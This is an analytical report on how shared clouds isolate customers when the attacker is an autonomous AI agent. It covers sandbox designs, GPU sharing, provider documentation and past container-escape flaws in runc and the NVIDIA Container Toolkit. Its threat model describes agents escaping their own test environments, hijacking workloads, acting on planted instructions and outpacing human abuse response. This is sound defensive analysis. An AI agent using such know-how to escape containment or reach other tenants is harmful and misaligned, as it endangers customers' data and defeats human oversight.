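# Cloud isolation between customers when the attacker is an autonomous AI agent

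## How shared clouds keep customers apart, and what that relies on

A cloud provider rents out computing on machines it runs. On many services, one machine runs code from several customers at once, or from one customer after another within seconds. A customer whose code or data shares the provider's machines with that of other customers is called a *tenant*. *Isolation boundaries* are the software and hardware mechanisms meant to stop code in one workload from reading or changing anything outside it. As a further safeguard, the provider's staff look for abusive customers and shut them down.

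Engineers built most of this isolation with human attackers in mind. An *autonomous AI agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses itself, with little or no human direction. Whether the isolation holds against such an agent depends on what its designers assumed about how much an attack costs, how fast it proceeds and how long an attacker keeps trying.

### Why providers share machines

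Sharing hardware is cheaper, and for small jobs the savings determine whether the service can exist. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the software under two of Amazon's *serverless* products, which run customers' code and let the provider decide when and where it runs. Those products already handled trillions of requests a month. According to the paper, the economics at that scale require many customers' workloads to run on the same hardware. Providers compete on the number of applications that fit on one server, which *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) calls deployment density.

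Graphics processors (GPUs), which train and run most AI models, cost far more than ordinary processors and sit idle much of the time. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a production study in which GPUs reserved for interactive coding sessions were idle over 81% of the time. Its own survey of about 5,000 coding notebooks explains why. More than a third never used a GPU. In the rest, a median of one-fifth of the steps needed one, and the median such step ran for about eight seconds. A prototype that released the GPU after every step used 43 to 70% fewer GPU-hours than reserving it for the whole session. *NotebookOS* (Carver and Zhang, 2025) had described the same problem with idle reservations a year earlier.

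Scarcity used to be the other reason to share GPUs, but it has eased recently. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November 2026, describes a sudden oversupply. Cheaper GPUs reduce the pressure to share them but do not remove it, because an idle GPU still earns nothing.

Providers also have to limit waiting time. Wu and colleagues take one second as the longest delay a user will accept between pressing "run" and seeing the code start. That is hard to achieve when each request starts a full virtual machine, so providers keep large hosts running and start smaller environments on them. These have historically provided weaker isolation. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the company's engineers first had to choose between containers, which were fast but didn't isolate customers strongly,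 and virtual machines, which were safer but heavier.

### Three kinds of platform

A *serverless GPU platform* runs a customer's code on graphics processors on demand, without the customer managing a server. The platform starts a worker process when a request comes in, bills for the time it runs, and then reclaims it, though it may keep it warm for a while first. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) explains that this arrangement suits work that comes in bursts. Many of the systems built for language models still give each job a GPU to itself, so customers use the same card one at a time and the provider has to clear it between them.

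Shared container hosts are the most general of the three. An operator runs many customers' packaged programs (*containers*) on a common pool of machines (a *cluster*), usually with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and supervises the containers. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide to sharing clusters, distinguishes teams inside one organisation, who partly trust each other, from outside customers, who may never see the cluster at all. Isolation is difficult when strangers run code of their own choosing on the same host, and for that case AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends strict network rules and an extra wrapper around each container.

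A *hosted notebook*, such as Google's Colab or Kaggle, is an interactive coding page whose code runs on a provider's machines. The user runs a few lines at a time and sees the output, while a long-running process keeps the variables in memory. The product is designed to run arbitrary code, so users can do it without exploiting a flaw. A session can also stay open for hours, which gives the user time to explore the system. Hosted notebooks and serverless computing are starting to overlap, since the LooseLeaf prototype runs each GPU step of a notebook as a serverless job.

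### One job, from upload to execution

Suppose a small company uploads a program that adapts a language model to its own customer records. The upload first reaches the *control plane*, the management systems that create workloads, hold credentials and assign permissions. The control plane checks the account, picks a machine and issues the keys the job needs to fetch its data. Permissions keep tenants apart at this stage by allowing the company's account to access only its own workloads and storage. The Kubernetes maintainers rank this authorization above every other kind of control-plane isolation, because a tenant who could edit another's settings could also switch off the remaining protections. Tenants usually share the management service itself, though an operator can build a virtual control plane for each one at extra cost.

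On the chosen machine, the program starts as a *container*, a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. Containers on a host normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and can reach the disk or network only by sending the kernel requests known as system calls. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes how Linux namespaces give each container its private view, while control groups cap the processor time and memory it can use. The containers still share a kernel, so a flaw in it can allow a *container escape*, in which code in a container gains access to the host or to other workloads on it. *TrEnv-X* (2025) gives this as the reason container-only platforms are less secure.

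So operators who expect hostile code add a second layer of isolation around the container. One option is a *user-space kernel*, a program that handles most of a container's system calls so that few reach the host kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the best-known example, in which a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and carries out its own version, passing none straight through. The Sentry can make only a short, fixed list of calls to the host, so an attacker who took it over would need a further flaw in one of those calls. All tenants still share the host kernel, but their code can reach much less of it.

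The other version is a *microVM*, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. If the company's program corrupts that kernel, it still controls only its own virtual machine. The *hypervisor* is the software layer that runs virtual machines and, with help from the processor's memory protection, separates them from each other and from the host. Virtual machines still share the hypervisor, the code that imitates disks and network cards for them, and the physical processor. On Linux, the usual hypervisor is part of the host kernel, and the host runs a microVM as a process restricted by the same namespaces and control groups as a plain container.

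Most systems papers rank microVMs above containers for isolation without much argument. Ranking microVMs against user-space kernels such as gVisor is harder. gVisor's developers, who have a product to defend, argue that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more secure, because a virtual machine's emulated devices can be more complex than a simple system call. That limited claim seems right, because security depends on how much privileged code a tenant can reach, which varies with the configuration.

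Next the job needs its GPU, and here the quality of the separation varies most. An operator has three common ways to put several jobs on one card:

- *Time-slicing* gives each job the whole card in turns. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that jobs sharing a card this way have no memory isolation and no fault isolation from each other.
- *Multi-Process Service* lets jobs run at the same moment on separate groups of computing units, with memory and cache in common. A fatal error in one job takes down every other job running on the card, and *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) therefore judges the method unsuitable for several users.
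- *Multi-Instance GPU* cuts the card into partitions in hardware. Each partition, as NVIDIA documents it, has its own computing units, its own banks of cache and its own path to memory.

*Energy-Aware Scheduling* reports that Multi-Process Service has become the preferred way to share a GPU among language models, because hardware partitions are coarse, short of memory and hard to reconfigure. This choice trades some safety for lower cost. It can be reasonable when a company serves several of its own models on one card, because outsiders send questions to the models but don't run code there. It would be a poor choice for running strangers' programs.

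Tenants in containers on one host share the GPU driver, the privileged software through which programs operate the card, even when the card itself is partitioned in hardware. A user-space kernel does little about this, since gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes relaying GPU driver operations to the host kernel's own drivers. A GPU job therefore has a route to privileged host code that an ordinary job in the same sandbox lacks.

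Once the job is running, network rules decide which other workloads it can reach and what *outbound access* it has, meaning the connections it may open to the outside. By default, every pod (a group of one or more containers) in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to every other pod without encryption and look up the names of other tenants' services. An operator can write rules against this, but these have no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces them.

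Outbound access is especially hard to block on a notebook service because users expect to download software packages from the internet. Wu and colleagues counted 717 different packages in their notebooks, and more than half of the GPU steps used at least one outside the twelve most popular. A provider can offer a filtered mirror of packages or leave outbound access mostly open.

The control plane still manages each machine while the job runs. In Kubernetes it does this through the kubelet, a program on each machine that has its own permissions. Some operators give each tenant separate machines so that an attacker who escapes onto one finds no other tenant's workloads there. The Kubernetes maintainers caution that a skilled attacker could still use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the machine, to reach tenants elsewhere in the cluster. Moving from one compromised system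 to others, usually with credentials found on the first, is called *lateral movement*.

### The attacker

Four properties define the attacker here, and superior cleverness is not among them.

*Speed* means acting soon after learning something, such as trying to exploit a flaw shortly after it is published. *Persistence* means carrying on with dull work, such as reading every configuration file on a system, long after a person would have stopped. *Parallel work* means running many copies at once, against many targets or along many lines of attack on one. *Low cost per attempt* means that each further attempt costs roughly as much as the computing it uses, with no specialist's time to pay for. An agent could have all four without being a highly skilled hacker.

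The last property matters because much of cloud security is an argument about prices. The engineer who wrote Cloud Native Now's *The New Multi-Tenant Challenge*, whose company runs coding agents on its customers' behalf, says that stacked controls make successful attacks "impractical rather than merely unlikely". Impractical for whom depends on what a failure costs. Take an attack that works once in a thousand tries, so that on average an attacker needs a thousand of them. If each takes $500 of a specialist's time, the expected bill is half a million dollars and few targets are worth it. At one dollar a try the bill is a thousand dollars. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

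Two things make this arithmetic less favorable to the attacker. A thousand copies of one model tend to take similar approaches and may all fail in the same way, in which case the thousandth attempt adds nothing. A failed attempt can also be easy to detect, and if it gets the account closed, the attacker has to pay for a new one.

Where the agent starts also matters. In the simplest case, it *rents an account* as a paying or free-tier customer and starts inside its own container, with the same outbound access as any tenant. To harm anyone else on the platform, it must get past an isolation boundary or find a shared service that trusts it too much. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a design for company AI systems that serve many tenants, calls this adversary a malicious tenant and lists it separately from a compromised client.

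An agent that *hijacks a customer's workload* starts better placed because it already has that customer's data, credentials and good standing. It can do the customer serious harm without crossing any boundary between tenants. The hijacked workload may itself be an AI agent. Cloud Native Now's engineer worries that a coding agent could read a planted instruction in one customer's files and leak another customer's source code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, notes that many coding agents run shell commands with little or no human confirmation, and that their sandboxes inherit the weaknesses of the underlying containers.

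The third position does not require an outside criminal. Developers test agents in closed environments, and an agent may *break out of its own test environment* while pursuing its assigned task. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) model such an environment as a bounded experiment and use "residual risk" for whatever gets out despite the controls. If the test runs on a rented cloud, other tenants are outside that boundary. The account belongs to a respectable laboratory, which may be slow to suspect its own experiment. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. The figure does not count escapes, but it shows that an agent can leave its assigned scope without an attacker's instruction.

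### The six assumptions

The assumptions listed below are an inference from how the boundaries fit together. None of the documentation cited above lists them in this form, though some of its wording comes close. Each assumption may well be true, but the four properties challenge some more than others.

1. **Escape flaws are rare and costly to find.** Every wrapper described above works by shrinking the amount of privileged code a tenant can reach, on the theory that less code holds fewer usable flaws. gVisor's developers call exploits against the support code of virtual machines "rare" in passing, while adding that one may give unfettered access to the system. Rarity on the record has two possible causes, though. Perhaps few flaws exist, or perhaps few people have had the time and skill to look. Persistence and low cost per attempt strain the assumption only in the second case, because they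 add searching and do not add flaws. Parallel work helps as well, since copies can search different parts of the code.

2. **Patches arrive before exploitation.** The same developers describe bugs in the system-call interface as "readily fixed", and also as the most common kind to be exploited. Both can be true if the fix usually wins the race. The race has several legs: someone must report the flaw, the maker must write a fix, and every operator must install it on every host, where a restart may interrupt customers. Publishing the fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. Speed is the property that strains this assumption, and parallel work adds to it by letting one attacker try many unpatched hosts in the same hour. Against a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when it is first exploited, the assumption offers nothing to begin with, and the operator falls back on the flaw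 having been hard to find.

3. **Hardware leaks are too slow or uncertain to be worth pursuing.** A *side channel* leaks information through shared hardware behaviour, such as timing, and not through a permitted data path. It usually requires *co-location*, two tenants' workloads running on the same physical machine. Designers often set the problem aside. *Securing the Agent* declares side channels out of scope, gVisor's developers say that a user-space kernel can do little about them, and NVIDIA, when Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, reported a leak between its hardware partitions, answered that the leakage was coarse-grained and not a security issue. Speed hardly matters here, because the hardware sets the pace of the leak. Persistence does: "too slow" usually means too slow for a person to bother with. Low cost per attempt bears on the uncertainty, including the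 uncertainty of landing beside a worthwhile victim.

4. **Shared services, stored credentials and the control plane are out of a tenant's reach.** If they are within reach, a tenant may not need an escape at all. "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," gVisor's developers write, with an exploitable service on the host as their example. This assumption differs from the first in a practical way. A kernel flaw is the same everywhere and one patch closes it, whereas an over-generous permission is one operator's own mistake and no vendor will ship a fix. Finding such mistakes means reading a great many settings and trying a great many keys, which is tedious more than it is difficult. Persistence therefore strains it most. Parallel work lets many copies check many services, and speed counts once a working credential turns up, before its owner replaces it.

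5. **Abusive accounts are costly to open and look unlike ordinary ones.** *Abuse response* is a provider's work of spotting, investigating and shutting down customers or workloads that break its rules, and it leans on both halves of this sentence. Low cost per attempt and parallel work strain the first half if an agent can fill in forms and keep many accounts going at once. Payment checks push back, since a stolen card or a verified phone number costs money whoever types it in. The second half is under strain from an unexpected side, the honest customers. GPU steps in Wu and colleagues' notebooks ran for anything from milliseconds to hours, so "ordinary" was already broad. Cloud Native Now repeats a forecast that 40% of enterprise applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Where customers run agents of their own, machine-paced activity is weak evidence of abuse. An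 agent in a hijacked workload sidesteps the whole assumption, because the account is real and somebody else opened it.

6. **People can respond before serious damage is done.** An alert has to reach someone, who has to understand it and decide whether to cut off what may be a paying customer in the middle of a job. Speed strains this assumption directly. Parallel work strains it by a different route, since twenty incidents at once can exhaust a team that would handle one well. Serverless platforms add a difficulty of their own: the platform may already have reclaimed the worker by the time anyone looks, leaving only whatever logs the provider chose to keep. An automatic cut-off would be faster, at the price of sometimes stopping an innocent customer's work. How much damage fits into the interval depends on the earlier boundaries. An intruder confined to one container with no useful credentials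 can do little in an hour, and one holding a control-plane key can do a great deal in a minute.

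## What providers document about their isolation

Engineers who write isolation software mostly assume in their documentation that the tenant is hostile and that some of their own code will fail. Cloud providers write for customers and security reviewers, and their documentation tends to be vaguer. Both kinds of documentation matter because a good sandbox can fail to protect customers if the operator leaves it off or turns on an option that weakens it.

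### Firecracker

Firecracker runs the microVMs used by two Amazon services, Lambda (short functions) and Fargate (containers). Agache and colleagues designed it so that different customers' functions could share hardware without gaining privileges or leaking information to each other. Amazon's threat model includes side channels, which designers often exclude.

Most of Firecracker's protection comes from leaving out code, because a tenant can probe the code behind every emulated device. In *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues explain that they built Firecracker by removing more than half of an existing program, crosvm. The result had 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, the general-purpose program for the same job, and had no BIOS or PCI, the standard connection for expansion cards. Firecracker also gives its guests raw disk blocks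 rather than access to the host's files, so each guest's own kernel runs the file-system code. A tenant who triggers a bug in that code damages only their own guest.

In case an attacker takes over Firecracker itself, Amazon runs it in a restricted environment that a component called the jailer sets up before the guest boots. The attacker would still have to escape that environment. Against side channels, Amazon switches off hyperthreading (running two threads on one processor core at once) and turns on the kernel's defences, accepting some loss of speed. According to gVisor's documentation, nothing stops one virtual machine from exploiting a particular processor flaw against another on the same core, and switching off hyperthreading closes that gap.

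### gVisor

gVisor's 2019 introduction to its security starts from the possibility that an attacker with enough time and resources will get through. The developers' aim was to make each layer as costly and slow to attack as possible. A 2020 gVisor post on networking adds that each component should trust the others as little as possible. This is a candid account of defence by price, and for that reason it is exposed to an attacker whose time costs almost nothing.

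The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, reimplements Linux's system calls from scratch in a memory-safe language, so a flaw in Linux's version of a call is unlikely to exist in the Sentry's. The Sentry also has limited access to the host. It can't create network sockets there unless the operator turns on host networking, and a separate helper process manages the container's files and gives the Sentry the ones it needs. The developers continuously test the Sentry with malformed input to find bugs.

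gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* shows how the developers picture an attack. Their main scenario is a tenant who already has full administrator rights inside the sandbox. Taking over the Sentry is "a notable bug" but does not count as an escape, because the attacker still has to get through the Linux restrictions around it. The policy treats reaching another sandbox on the same host as a serious failure in its own right.

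### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

CPUs have long had hardware that isolates programs from each other. A program can access only the memory the kernel has given it, and it reaches devices through system calls that a sandbox can intercept. A GPU job bypasses some of these protections by design.

The Nvidia driver is the largest problem, because gVisor's developers did not write a replacement for it as they did for Linux's system calls. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a gVisor design proposal, has the Sentry copy each request a program makes to the driver and reissue it to the real driver on the host. The Sentry forwards only requests that the developers have explicitly implemented, which limits what an attacker can target, but the host driver still acts on those requests. The proposal also lists extra isolation between GPU jobs as a non-goal. The Linux filter around the Sentry is less useful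 here because it can check the type of request the Sentry is making but not the details stored in memory. It therefore gives the host limited protection if an attacker takes over the Sentry.

The same proposal says that NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in "moderately large batches" every three or four months. NVIDIA gives too little detail for gVisor's developers to work out how many of those flaws stricter filtering would stop. NVIDIA also doesn't promise a stable interface between versions, so the proxy may have to support several versions at once.

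A GPU uses *direct memory access* to move data to and from the computer's main memory by itself, so the processor's own checks do not apply. Many machines have a separate hardware unit, called an IOMMU, that limits which memory a device can reach. On gVisor's user mailing list, Ge asked whether gVisor would stop a job from issuing arbitrary transfers on a machine without an IOMMU, and Liu replied that gVisor adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver configures (Liu and Ge, 2023). Perot (2023) likewise warns users in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* that the driver and the hardware, not gVisor, enforce isolation on the card itself.

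*Unified memory*, which the processor and the GPU share, adds another complication. The driver moves pages of it between the two as either needs them. The Sentry cannot see the GPU's half of that traffic, so the proposal is to map the driver's memory directly into the program, as happens without a sandbox.

The ways of dividing a card also vary by card model. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide for operators, describes one method for NVIDIA's current data-centre cards and refers owners of older cards elsewhere for a different one. gVisor's *package nvproxy* lists five supported models. An operator with several card models may therefore be unable to use the same isolation boundary on all of them. According to gVisor's proposal, Multi-Process Service may not be safe to offer to sandboxed containers because it does not isolate one job's errors from another's.

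*Passthrough* avoids much of the driver problem by giving a whole card to one virtual machine and running the driver inside that machine. A driver flaw then gives the tenant control of a virtual machine they were already renting, although isolation still depends on the hardware and its memory gate. Google Compute Engine attaches GPUs this way, according to gVisor's proposal. The strongest kind of boundary can still be the hardest to offer to GPU customers, because passthrough reserves a whole card for one customer, which is expensive, and normally relies on PCI, which Firecracker's team had removed.

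### What the services say

Modal, a serverless GPU platform, states that each container runs in its own sandbox, "using primitives like gVisor or microVMs". Automated tests continuously check that isolation holds. Modal's *Networking and security* describes two versions of its Sandboxes, the product for running untrusted code: one runs on gVisor and the other in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. But Modal's *VM Sandboxes*, written while the feature was open only to selected customers, lists GPUs as unsupported. If that is still true, a sandboxed GPU job at Modal runs under gVisor and depends on the host's driver.

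Google Cloud's *Security design overview* describes two environments for Cloud Run, one built on gVisor and the other on microVMs. Both isolate each instance with two layers, a hardware-backed one equivalent to a separate virtual machine and a software kernel. An instance may hold several of one customer's containers, and Google warns that the separation between those containers is weaker. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code* says that companies hosting other people's programs need a stronger boundary than a container alone.

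Google documents less about the GPU card. According to Google Cloud's *GPU support for services*, each instance can have one GPU, with 24 or 96 gigabytes of memory depending on the model. Those are the full capacities of the two cards on offer, which suggests that an instance has a whole card to itself while it runs. The page does not confirm this or specify whether the driver runs on the host or inside the instance's virtual machine.

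Runpod rents GPUs by the container and offers hosted JupyterLab notebooks in those containers. Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* states that a running container, which Runpod calls a Pod, has its GPUs to itself. The machine usually holds four to eight GPUs and can host other customers' Pods at the same time. Runpod calls this "container isolation on shared physical hardware" and mentions neither a user-space kernel nor a virtual machine. If it uses neither, customers on the same machine share a host kernel and a GPU driver. The guide says that a container's files disappear when the Pod ends, but it does not mention clearing the GPU's memory before the next customer uses it.

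On managed Kubernetes, the isolation boundary depends on which options the operator and customer choose. gVisor's reporting policy lists GKE Sandbox, part of Google's Kubernetes service, as one product built on gVisor. Google also restricts the workload settings that customers can submit in the service's Autopilot mode. Gardener, an open-source project for managing clusters, can run GPU jobs under gVisor if an operator turns the feature on and installs the drivers. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for isolated workloads, suggests gVisor for hosts that can't run nested virtual machines. For tenants who need a separate kernel, it suggests Kata Containers, which runs each workload in a small virtual machine.

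The providers agree most on outbound access, which is mostly open by default. A Modal Sandbox can connect to any public address unless the customer restricts it, and Cloud Run sends traffic straight to the internet by default. Most of the services that specialise in running AI-generated code are similar. E2B's *Security and compliance* says each sandbox has its own microVM and kernel, but E2B's *Internet access* says outbound access is on by default. Vercel's sandboxes also start with no restriction. Daytona is an exception, and its *Network Limits (Firewall)* says the default limits depend on the customer's account tier. Where access is open by default, customers have to build the boundary that many of them rely on to stop stolen data from leaving.

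| Service | Kernel shared? | GPU shared? | Stated boundary | Default outbound access | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal Sandboxes on gVisor | Yes, behind gVisor | Not disclosed in its security pages | The sandbox, against the host and other workloads | Any public address | Network limits, credentials, own code and packages |
| Modal Sandboxes on virtual machines | No | No GPU support in the restricted release | A virtual machine with its own kernel | Any public address | As above |
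| Google Cloud Run | No, by its description of a hardware-backed layer | One GPU per instance; any sharing of the card not disclosed | The instance | Public internet | Network limits, permissions, separating its own tenants |
| Runpod Pods | Apparently, since it names only containers | No, while the Pod runs | The container | Not disclosed in its security guide | Access keys, updates to own software, deleting stored data |

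### Who is responsible for what

There can be several parties between a sandbox's developers and the person whose code runs in it, and each leaves some of the security work to the next. Under gVisor's policy, its developers accept responsibility for flaws in gVisor itself. They do not count a breach as a gVisor vulnerability if it results from an operator sharing a host folder with the sandbox or giving it access to the service that starts containers, and they tell researchers to report such breaches to the operator.

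Modal divides responsibility similarly. It patches its platform and supplies the isolation, while customers patch their own packages and code. Customers who run strangers' programs or AI-written code must also choose the restricted products, limit outbound access and running time, and keep credentials away from untrusted work. An older copy of Modal's security page lists far fewer customer responsibilities, mostly about backups, and none for untrusted code. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, Modal treated the failure as the customer's responsibility.

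This division is reasonable, because a provider can't know which websites a customer's program needs or whether an open web address is a mistake. Still, Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Serverless AI Security* that confusion over who is responsible often produces gaps. An agent that checks thousands of customers' settings could find such gaps even if only a few customers are confused.

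The split becomes more complicated when a customer runs a platform with tenants of its own. Google recommends that such a company give each tenant a separate *project*, the unit Google uses to group resources and permissions, and keep those projects in a different folder from its own code. The company can put several tenants in one project, but their separation then depends on the company setting permissions correctly. Google still isolates instances from each other, but the company decides what each tenant's credentials can reach.

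### Which assumptions the designs rely on

**Escape flaws are rare.** Firecracker and gVisor rely on an attacker being unable to find usable flaws in two layers at once, not on flaws being rare in any single layer, since both are designed to withstand the failure of one. Suppose a given budget gives an attacker a 1-in-100 chance of finding a flaw in each layer. If the two searches are independent, the chance of finding both flaws is 1 in 10,000. If agents make searching ten times cheaper, each chance rises to about 1 in 10, and the chance of finding both rises to about 1 in 100. (These figures are also invented, and the tenfold rise ignores diminishing returns.) In this example, two layers are still much safer than one, but an attacker is about a hundred times more likely to break both than before.

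GPU access weakens the argument for gVisor's two layers, because a flaw in the host's GPU driver might let an attacker bypass both. Cloud Run also has a hardware-backed layer, but it helps only if the driver sits inside it. Runpod depends most on the absence of such flaws because it documents only one layer, so a single flaw in the host kernel or the GPU driver could be enough for an attacker to escape.

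Modal commits to fixing critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours and high-severity ones within a week. Few companies publish such short deadlines. But these deadlines run from when a fix becomes available, and by then attackers can usually study it too. Even a day is a long time when the attacker is a fast agent. Google can make emergency patches available "within hours", but that commitment covers the base software it supplies for customers' containers, not the hosts beneath them. Runpod's guide tells customers to update their own software and gives no timetable for updating the hosts.

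**The designs assume that hardware leaks are not worth pursuing.** Amazon's design relies on this assumption less than the others do, because the company gave up processor speed to reduce the leaks it knew about. gVisor leaves preventing these leaks to whoever runs the host. Runpod promises that GPUs are reserved, which removes one opportunity for leaks because two customers never use the same card at the same time. Cloud Run probably gains the same benefit if each instance gets a full card.

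**Access to credentials and shared services differs between products, even within one company.** Modal's Sandboxes start with no access to the customer's other resources, whereas its ordinary Functions have that access by default, so an attacker who hijacks a Function starts with more access than one in a Sandbox. Cloud Run gives each sandbox its own credentials, but workloads use a general-purpose default identity unless the customer creates a dedicated one, which Google recommends for sensitive work. On Runpod, a customer can limit an access key to particular services but not to a single Pod, and the guide advises treating any key that reaches Pods as access to the whole account.

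All of these controls limit how much of *one customer's* property an intruder can reach. The providers say much less about their own control planes, whose failure could expose every customer. Google describes its control plane and outbound network as separate components, but this doesn't show how well they would withstand an attack by a tenant.

**Abusive accounts are costly and easy to notice.** Google warns that any platform running untrusted code will attract abuse, and by default it takes abusive workloads down automatically. It also suggests separate billing accounts for free and paying tenants, so that it can rate their reputations separately. However, new Google Cloud customers receive $300 in credit, and a project's first GPU deployment in a region comes with an automatic quota of three GPUs. The quota doesn't make the GPUs free, but it means nobody has to approve a first request.

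Runpod, by contrast, does not actively monitor workloads on its Secure Cloud tier. Customers with confidential data may well prefer this, but it means Runpod must rely more on account checks, billing patterns and outside complaints to catch an abusive tenant.

Providers make few promises on their isolation pages about whether people can respond to an intrusion in time. Modal keeps container logs for one day on its cheapest plan and 30 days on the next, so on the cheapest plan, the logs of a weekend intrusion may be gone before an investigator hears about it. Customers can tighten a running Sandbox's outbound rules without restarting it, which cuts any connection the new rules forbid. This could happen at machine speed if software made the decision. Otherwise a person has to notice the problem first, and Modal makes customers responsible for monitoring their applications.

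### What the documents leave open

A provider's security pages can seem to contradict each other. Runpod's guide says that "Secure Cloud" refers to the hardware's location in vetted partners' data centres, and that its Pods can share machines with other customers' Pods. Runpod's enterprise page says that Secure Cloud and private pools isolate workloads from other tenants. Both could be true if "isolated" means in separate containers, but a buyer could easily read the enterprise page as promising separate machines. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an outside review of GPU clouds, reports that several Runpod customers said the company doesn't tell them whose hardware their workloads will run on.

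Audits help by testing whether a company follows the controls it has described. Runpod says that its certifications cover its own security management system and that its partner data centres hold theirs separately. Modal provides its audit report on request. These audits don't look for undiscovered kernel flaws or show what an agent would find after a month inside a container.

Configuration is even harder to judge from outside. gVisor has one option that lets the Sentry open host files directly and another that connects a sandbox to the host's network software. The developers document both, and an operator might turn on either for speed. Each increases what an attacker could reach from inside the sandbox, and a provider need not say on its security page whether either is on.

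## The public record of container escapes and cross-customer flaws

Security researchers regularly break the boundaries that providers document. Most report a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has a fix. Flaws in widely used software get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, but flaws in a provider's own service often don't. Small teams of people found nearly all the flaws below, so the record is a rough baseline for what a faster and cheaper attacker might find.

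### runc

On most container hosts, a small program called runc sets up each container's private view of the machine and starts the container. It runs with full administrator rights on the host (*root*) while handling an image, the packaged files that a customer uploads. A mistake in this step can give the customer root on the host.

Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found such a mistake in every version of runc. Sarai, a runc maintainer, explained in *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as root. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736 runc* (2019) dates from 10 January, a month before the public fix on 11 February. Sarai planned to hold back working attack code for another week so that operators could update first, but someone without advance notice of the flaw published their own version within two days, as Sarai confirmed.

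Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the next major escape, CVE-2024-21626, in November 2023. The cause was an internal reference that runc left open, which a malicious image could use to reach the host. According to *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024), McNamara reported it on 11 December and the maintainers released a fix on 31 January, 51 days later. Amazon and Google released updates the same day, partly because the maintainers had notified vendors two weeks earlier. Snyk searched popular public build files for signs of exploitation and found none, though the search was not exhaustive.

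On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, credits Lei Wang of Huawei, Li Fubang, and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker with finding them. Each flaw let a malicious image misdirect some of runc's privileged operations and could give an attacker control of the host. The fix took more than 20 patches. Vendors received the advisory on 16 October. It doesn't give the date of the first report or mention any attacks.

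One of the three was a more sophisticated version of a flaw from 2019. The maintainers had expected it and discussed it at conferences as future work, but they received the report before finishing a fuller defence. Sarai described all three as "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and contacted the developers of other container runtimes. Two of those runtimes, youki and crun, seemed to have similar flaws.

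A third runtime, LXC, also seemed to have similar bugs, but its developers already treat containers without *user namespaces* as insecure. User namespaces are a Linux feature that can make the administrator inside a container an ordinary user outside it. When used correctly, they block the 2019 escape and two of the three from 2025. An operator who turned them on in response to the 2019 flaw would have been protected from those two before anyone reported them.

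### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

GPU hosts need another privileged program, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects a container to the host's GPU driver. It does this from the host, before the container's restrictions are fully in force. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, had been looking for leaks between customers on the GPU itself, but they put that work aside when they saw how many ways the toolkit might let a container escape.

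Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. The toolkit relied on files in the customer's image staying the same while it worked. A malicious image could change them, gain access to every file on the host and then take control of it. Wiz found vulnerable systems at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could have used the flaw to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit could place host files inside its sandbox, although taking over the host was harder on some versions of Linux.

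Amazon released updated machine images within a week, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). But NVIDIA's fix was incomplete, as Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reported, and operators needed a second one in 2025, so even those who had patched promptly were exposed in the meantime. MITRE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment on the day of the first fix, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

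Wiz then found CVE-2025-23266, a simpler flaw in the same toolkit. Whenever a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host to set up access to the driver, because the container lacks the rights to do this itself. The standard for container runtimes allows several types of helper, and NVIDIA used a type that takes on settings from the customer's image unless the helper's developers prevent it. Some of those settings can change what code a program runs, so a customer's image could control a root process on the host.

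Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a three-line build file was enough to escape a container. The attack did not require a flaw in the kernel or the GPU. On a shared GPU host, an attacker could have read or altered every other customer's data and models. Hardware partitions on the GPU would not have prevented this, because an attacker with root controls the host that manages them. A separate virtual machine for each customer would have limited the damage, provided NVIDIA's container helper ran inside it.

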